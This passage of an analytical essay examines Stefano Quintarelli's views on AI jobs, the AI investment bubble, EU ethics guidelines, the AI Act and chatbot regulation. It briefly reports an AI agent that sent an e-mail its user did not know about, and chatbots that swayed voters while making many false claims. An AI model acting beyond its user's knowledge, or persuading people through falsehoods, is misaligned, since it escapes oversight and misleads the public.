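Quintarelli could reply, correctly, that someone chose to run the agent and is responsible for the result. But that person may have thought hard about values and responsibility and still not know what the agent did. We can't infer from a misdirected e-mail how likely the end of humanity is, but it does show that the problem can lie in the software as well as in the people who use it.

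### Jobs and the pace of change

Quintarelli suspects that many companies blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. In March 2026 he described several cases without naming the firms. In one, a small security company in financial trouble dismissed a graphic designer and blamed AI. In another, a listed company laid off hundreds of people before its quarterly results and said AI would do their work, then hired again because it wanted "the human touch". In the meantime, it had moved the cost of those staff into restructuring charges, which it left out of its main measure of operating profit. Giacomo (2026) replied that the practice was common enough to have a name, "AI-washing".

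The accounting trick is plausible and a good reason to distrust what companies say about AI and jobs. But the cases cannot show how common it is, and some employers can use AI as an excuse while others really do replace people with it. Quintarelli himself accepted in 2018 that technology removes jobs.

He also expects less upheaval than most people do. On 18 September 2026, the news agency ANSA (2026) reported his view that the future is not written and that things will probably happen more slowly than we expect. Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.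 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd's evidence concerns technical ability and revenue, whereas Quintarelli may have been thinking of change in offices, schools and courts. A hospital can take years to change a procedure even if a suitable program is available tomorrow. If that is what he meant, he could easily be right, and few of Todd's results would count against him. His statement looks poor as a forecast of how fast AI itself improves. He gave no date or measure for checking it.

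### The bubble

*La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* is mainly about money. Filacchioni, reviewing it for the nationalist outlet Il Primato Nazionale, draws an analogy with the railways, which went on carrying goods after the companies that had speculated on building them failed, and the internet, which kept growing after the dot-com crash. Quintarelli and his co-author, Emil Abirascid, ask whether AI could follow the same course. Filacchioni says the difficulty is separating what AI can already do, what depends on uncertain progress, and what investors have already priced into AI companies. Quintarelli thinks AI differs from earlier waves of enthusiasm because it can become a direct part of how firms decide and produce. He also wrote the preface to Paoletti's *Economia, impresa e umano nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, whose cover text compares AI to electricity in industrial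 capitalism.

He summarized his own argument on the Nexa list in May 2026, writing that AI is in a bubble but is not useless. He attributed the bubble partly to speculation and partly to the cost of the models, citing a remark by one of OpenAI's leaders that they currently cost more than humans. He wrote that the bubble will deflate, by a lot or a little, and that in the meantime some companies may raise enough from investors to survive until they can cover their own costs. Nardelli agreed, and added that governments might cover some of the losses, as they did after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

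Cost sets AI apart from the businesses in *Capitalismo immateriale*. Every answer from a language model uses computing power and electricity, so in this respect an AI company resembles a hotel more than a booking site. Size still helps, because a larger company can spread the huge fixed cost of training a model over more customers. But a company that charges less for an answer than it costs to produce will lose more money as it grows.

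The economist Raghuram Rajan accepts all of this and still has a very high opinion of the technology. In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) finds that language models can write referee reports on his papers that rival those of human experts, and he accepts that AI now outperforms people at many tasks. But he doubts that the euphoria in the markets is justified and worries that AI firms increasingly rely on debt.

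The Bank of England shares the worry about debt. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so that some of the chipmaker's sales are paid for with its own money. The Bank also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and noted that they depend on AI producing the profits investors expect.

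Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. This rules out a bubble in which nobody wants the product, but it does not settle whether the shares are worth their price, because an AI company has to pay for computing out of that revenue before it can repay anyone.

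Quintarelli's financial claim has held up better than his expectation of slow change. It is also hard to prove wrong, since he gives no date and allows for either a large or a small fall. But the revenue figures do make it more likely that, as he expects, some of these companies will last long enough to support themselves.

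## What AI rules did he help to draft, and what does he say about the AI Act?

Quintarelli helped to write AI principles in Brussels, as a member of the AI HLEG, and in Italy, where he supervised four researchers who drafted a paper on AI ethics. Neither group could make law, but several of their ideas resemble parts of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Quintarelli has since defended European AI rules on his blog.

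### The AI HLEG and its texts

The European Commission picked the group's members in spring 2018 after an open call. Sabine Köszegi, a member and professor of labour science, wrote that their job was to recommend policies and investments and to advise on ethical, legal and social questions. They also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum where the public could comment on drafts. Köszegi called the discussions "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

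At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, the Commission divided the members into two working groups, one for ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment. *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), published by the European Commission, lists Quintarelli among eight members who sent apologies. One absence proves little about his involvement, and he remained a member. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* allowed the Commission to replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. But there is no known account of which working group he joined or which passages he wrote. The members also issued their first draft "without prejudice" to their individual positions, so we can't treat every sentence in it as his opinion.

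A Commission official had warned the members not to spend all their time asking "What is AI?", but in April 2019 they published a definition. It describes AI systems as software, possibly combined with hardware, that pursues a complex goal by perceiving its surroundings through data, reasoning about them and deciding on the best action. Seven months later, Quintarelli proposed SALAMI to avoid such human-sounding language. The AI Act defines AI more plainly, as a system that "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. He would probably prefer that wording, but it follows a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, not his.

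The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI appeared the same month. They contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Trustworthy AI was supposed to be lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha et al. (2021) point out in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the guidelines covered only the ethical and robust parts. Lawmakers had to work out the lawful part.

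In June 2019 the group added 33 recommendations on policy and investment. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a notice from ALLAI, which members of the group founded, gives the number as more than 100, presumably because many have several parts. The recommendations include a ban on mass scoring of individuals. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*, the group also wanted AI systems to disclose that they are not human. The AI Act now requires this of chatbots unless it is already obvious that they are AI.

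The last main text, in July 2020, was a checklist developers can use to assess their own systems. More than 350 organisations and individuals had helped test an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Using the checklist is voluntary, and nobody outside the company checks the answers.

### From advice on human oversight to Article 14

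The guidelines describe three ways for humans to keep control of an AI system, such as a program that a company uses to rank job applicants. A recruiter "in the loop" can intervene in each decision. A recruiter "on the loop" monitors the program as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. Managers "in command" decide whether to use the program at all, and for what.

Article 14 of the AI Act turns this advice into a legal duty. The program's maker must design it so that the recruiter can understand its limits, interpret or overrule its ranking, and stop it. The design must also help her stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

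The group wrote its guidelines for AI systems in general, but Article 14 covers only those that the law classes as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring, lending or education. The employer must choose a recruiter with the competence, training and authority to overrule the program, but if she has one afternoon for 500 applications, she will probably still accept most of its ranking.

### Did industry soften the guidelines?

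Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, made the most serious accusation against it. In the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, he wrote that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He said that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry members then objected to the term "red lines" itself. The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", although he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

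The membership figures give his complaint some support. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, said the group finally had 50 members, 23 from industry, 17 from universities and 10 from civil society and public bodies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a journalistic investigation, reported that many of the experts who advised the EU also had funding ties to large technology companies. The members' list identified Quintarelli as chairman of AgID's steering committee, a public position, and did not mention that he also invested in technology companies.

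Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who ran the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, defended the group in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), calling the result a breakthrough because people from all types of backgrounds had produced it. This doesn't answer Metzinger's criticism, because a diverse group can still let its largest bloc remove the firmest language, especially when it needs a text that nearly everyone can accept.

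The June recommendations are a better reply, because they brought back a limit that Metzinger had wanted. Access Now, a digital rights group that had a member in the AI HLEG, criticised them for putting the rapid uptake of AI ahead of precautions, but its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the call for a ban on mass scoring. The AI Act has banned harmful forms of social scoring since February 2025, so the softer wording of the guidelines did not prevent a firm rule later. Quintarelli is not known to have commented on the red lines.

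### Redress by design

His views are easier to trace in *Una prospettiva etica sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), a paper he published with Francesco Corea, Fabio Fossa, Andrea Loreggia and Salvatore Sapienza. However, according to a note in the paper, the other four wrote the text under his supervision, and they did not all necessarily agree with every statement.

The paper starts with human dignity and derives principles from it for individuals, society and the world. It then lists rights, such as the right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and ends with ten areas for action. Much of this resembles other ethics codes of the period, including the AI HLEG's. The most original part is about what happens to people when an AI system makes a mistake.

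The paper compares AI with a speed camera. A properly tested camera measures a car's speed, so it is reasonable to fine the driver and let her appeal. But an AI system in perfect working order might still be wrong 2% of the time. If a benefits office used it for 50,000 claims a year, it would get 1,000 of them wrong. For the people affected, an appeal may be too slow or too expensive, or may come after the damage has spread online. The paper therefore proposes "redress by design", which means that designers should plan from the start for ways to find and correct wrong decisions, such as an alternative procedure or an ombudsman.

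They attribute the errors partly to AI systems being "non-deterministic", which is slightly off. A trained classifier usually gives the same answer to the same input, and it is wrong about some people because a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for everyone. The case for redress still stands, because it requires only that a system make mistakes at a predictable rate on decisions that matter.

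They apply the idea to copyright filters. A video platform that faces large penalties will set its filter to catch as many infringing videos as possible, so it will also block lawful ones. Under their proposal, the platform would publish a blocked video immediately if the uploader agreed to attach her identity to it, and a court could deal with any infringement later. This would help a musician whose own song had triggered the filter, but it would do much less for a dissident who can't safely give her name.

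"Redress by design" is also the best clue to Quintarelli's part in the AI HLEG. The glossary of the group's 2020 checklist explains the term much as the paper does, including the point that a perfectly functioning system can still make wrong decisions. He may have brought the idea to the group, or he may have taken it from the group's guidelines, which the paper cites as a source.

The paper also makes a good argument about scale. Police officers who compare mugshots by eye can check a few tens of thousands of people at most, while a face recognition program can check millions. The people who wrote Italy's constitution did not need to limit such searches, because the human effort required already limited them. The paper therefore suggests adding "frictions" that slow a system down where its scale could do harm.

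They also propose a public authority to monitor AI and keep error rates within democratically set targets. The English version, *A principle-based approach to AI* (Corea, Fossa and colleagues, 2022), adds that this authority could impose fines and explicitly recommends keeping a human in the loop.

They are less clear about who should pay when something goes wrong. They argue that responsibility should be assigned in advance, and never to the machine, but they don't choose between the developer, the seller and the user. EU law also leaves a gap. A new product liability directive, which takes effect across the EU on 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for software as well as physical goods, but only if the product is defective. A claimant wrongly turned down by a working system may be unable to point to a defect.

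### Italy's own strategy

Italy's Ministry of Economic Development also asked about 30 experts for a national AI strategy, and they published 82 proposals in July 2020. In November 2021 the government adopted a programme of 24 policies for 2022 to 2024, mainly on skills, research and the use of AI in business and public offices. In the text on its Docs Italia website, the government describes AI as a European priority with which Italy wants to align. It is unclear whether Quintarelli played any part in this.

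Italy also passed its own AI law in September 2025. It named two national authorities for AI, the cybersecurity agency and AgID, whose steering committee he had once chaired. The paper had suggested something similar six years earlier, but that doesn't show the government took the idea from him.

### Chatbots, teenagers and voters

Quintarelli's statements on generative AI are mostly short blog posts. In December 2025 he wrote that he was very worried by a report that a quarter of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. He supported a bill by the Italian deputy Giulia Pastorella to limit a chatbot's memory of a minor to a few days, so that the child would be less likely to form a relationship with the chatbot. He also thought that companies whose chatbots provide psychological support should accept the same obligations as professionals in the field,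 and predicted that they would refuse.

The memory limit is a clever idea because it targets a feature that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The drawback is that if a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, it might no longer have that information the following week, when she asks about something that would alarm anyone who remembered. His proposal on professional duties addresses the underlying problem, but it would be hard to apply to a general chatbot, because a teenager may describe her problems to one even if the company doesn't advertise therapy.

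He saw elections as a more immediate worry than superintelligence. He cited research in which a conversation with a biased chatbot swayed voters towards the opposing party's candidate more than political advertisements did. The chatbots persuaded voters by citing facts and evidence, but the most persuasive models also made the most false claims.

He has criticised publishers more than copyright law. When the New York Times sued the AI search company Perplexity, he wrote that managers would settle for crumbs in the short term while someone destroyed their garden. He is not known to have commented on the Italian privacy authority's order of March 2023, which led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about a month.

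### The Cannes declaration

In February 2026 Quintarelli signed the International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026). The signatories argue that freedom of thought must now include protection against manipulation on an industrial scale. They worry that whoever controls the main chatbots could influence the beliefs of hundreds of millions of people. This is close to Quintarelli's older argument about intermediaries, except that the intermediary is now a chatbot through which people get information.

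The declaration demands clear limits on services that simulate intimacy, including those where this is only a "foreseeable effect". Providers would have to warn users about dependency and give them an easy way to leave. The AI Act already bans some manipulative techniques, but only where these distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The declaration's limits would therefore cover many companion apps that the Act may not.

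The signatories of DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026) include people with influence on the law, such as Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the Commission. The declaration asks public authorities to name concrete measures within twelve months, or by February 2027.

The declaration has two weaknesses. It focuses on emotional manipulation, but the chatbots in the research on voters persuaded people with factual claims, many of them false. A ban on simulated intimacy would not have stopped them. The signatories also want Europe to build open-source models under a binding commitment that nobody will use them for manipulative companions, but this is very hard to enforce once a company can download a model and run it on its own computers. A licence that forbids particular uses is also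 not open source under the standard definition.

### Is the AI Act holding Europe back?

The AI Act applies in stages. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 will not apply until more than eight years after the guidelines.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation |
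| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending |
| August 2028 (postponed from August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission can now demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Quintarelli doubts that fines based on a company's size always work. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under a different law, he compared the fine with Elon Musk's personal fortune, because he thinks Musk runs X for politics rather than profit. He put it at 0.0003% of that fortune,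 but the true figure was nearer 0.03%, which is still very little.

The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The 2019 paper also leaned towards regulating uses, since it proposed an authority that would set targets for classes of applications. Quintarelli has no known statement on whether lawmakers were right to add the rules for models. He has complained that outsiders can't tell whether a model's solution is original. One of the new rules requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary won't show whether the data included a particular proof.

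He has been much clearer that Europe should regulate. "We should be proud of our regulation!" he wrote in December 2025, answering Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had said that EU rules were hurting European companies. Quintarelli asked for examples and doubted that Draghi knew what was in the law. He noted that California had passed a similar law and that several American states protect workers against discrimination by AI. He thinks Europe lags because American investors put in twenty times as much money, and he wants banks, insurers and pension funds to invest more in innovation. He is a partner in a venture capital fund, so he could benefit if they did.

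Quintarelli was not quite fair to accuse Draghi of wanting to scrap the law. In September 2025, Draghi had called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, which is roughly what happened. Quintarelli's main example is also weak. OpenAI had just bought a Polish company for about 500 million, and he took this as evidence that rules don't hold Europe back. The sale shows that Europeans can build a valuable AI company, but this one grew before most of the AI Act applied, and people who worry about European competitiveness complain about exactly this kind of sale to an American buyer.

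The best case against him comes from people who also want AI regulated, among them Loreggia, his co-author on the ethics papers. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, have no doubt that AI needs some form of regulation, but they call the AI Act long, tortuous, very hard to interpret, and full of uncertainties and ambiguities. A company with a large legal department can cope with this, but a start-up with eight employees may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its product is high-risk before it has any customers.

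Quintarelli argues that the absence of rules favours the largest companies, which are not European. But unclear rules can favour them too, as his own account of digital markets helps to explain. The cost of understanding the law is mostly fixed, so it is much lower per user for a company with a hundred million users than for a newcomer. The AI Act partly addresses this by setting lower maximum fines for small firms and letting them test products in supervised trials. His point about investment may still explain more of the gap with the United States, which existed long before the AI Act. But that does not justify the unclear drafting, because a clearer law could protect the same people at a lower cost to the small European companies he wants to help.
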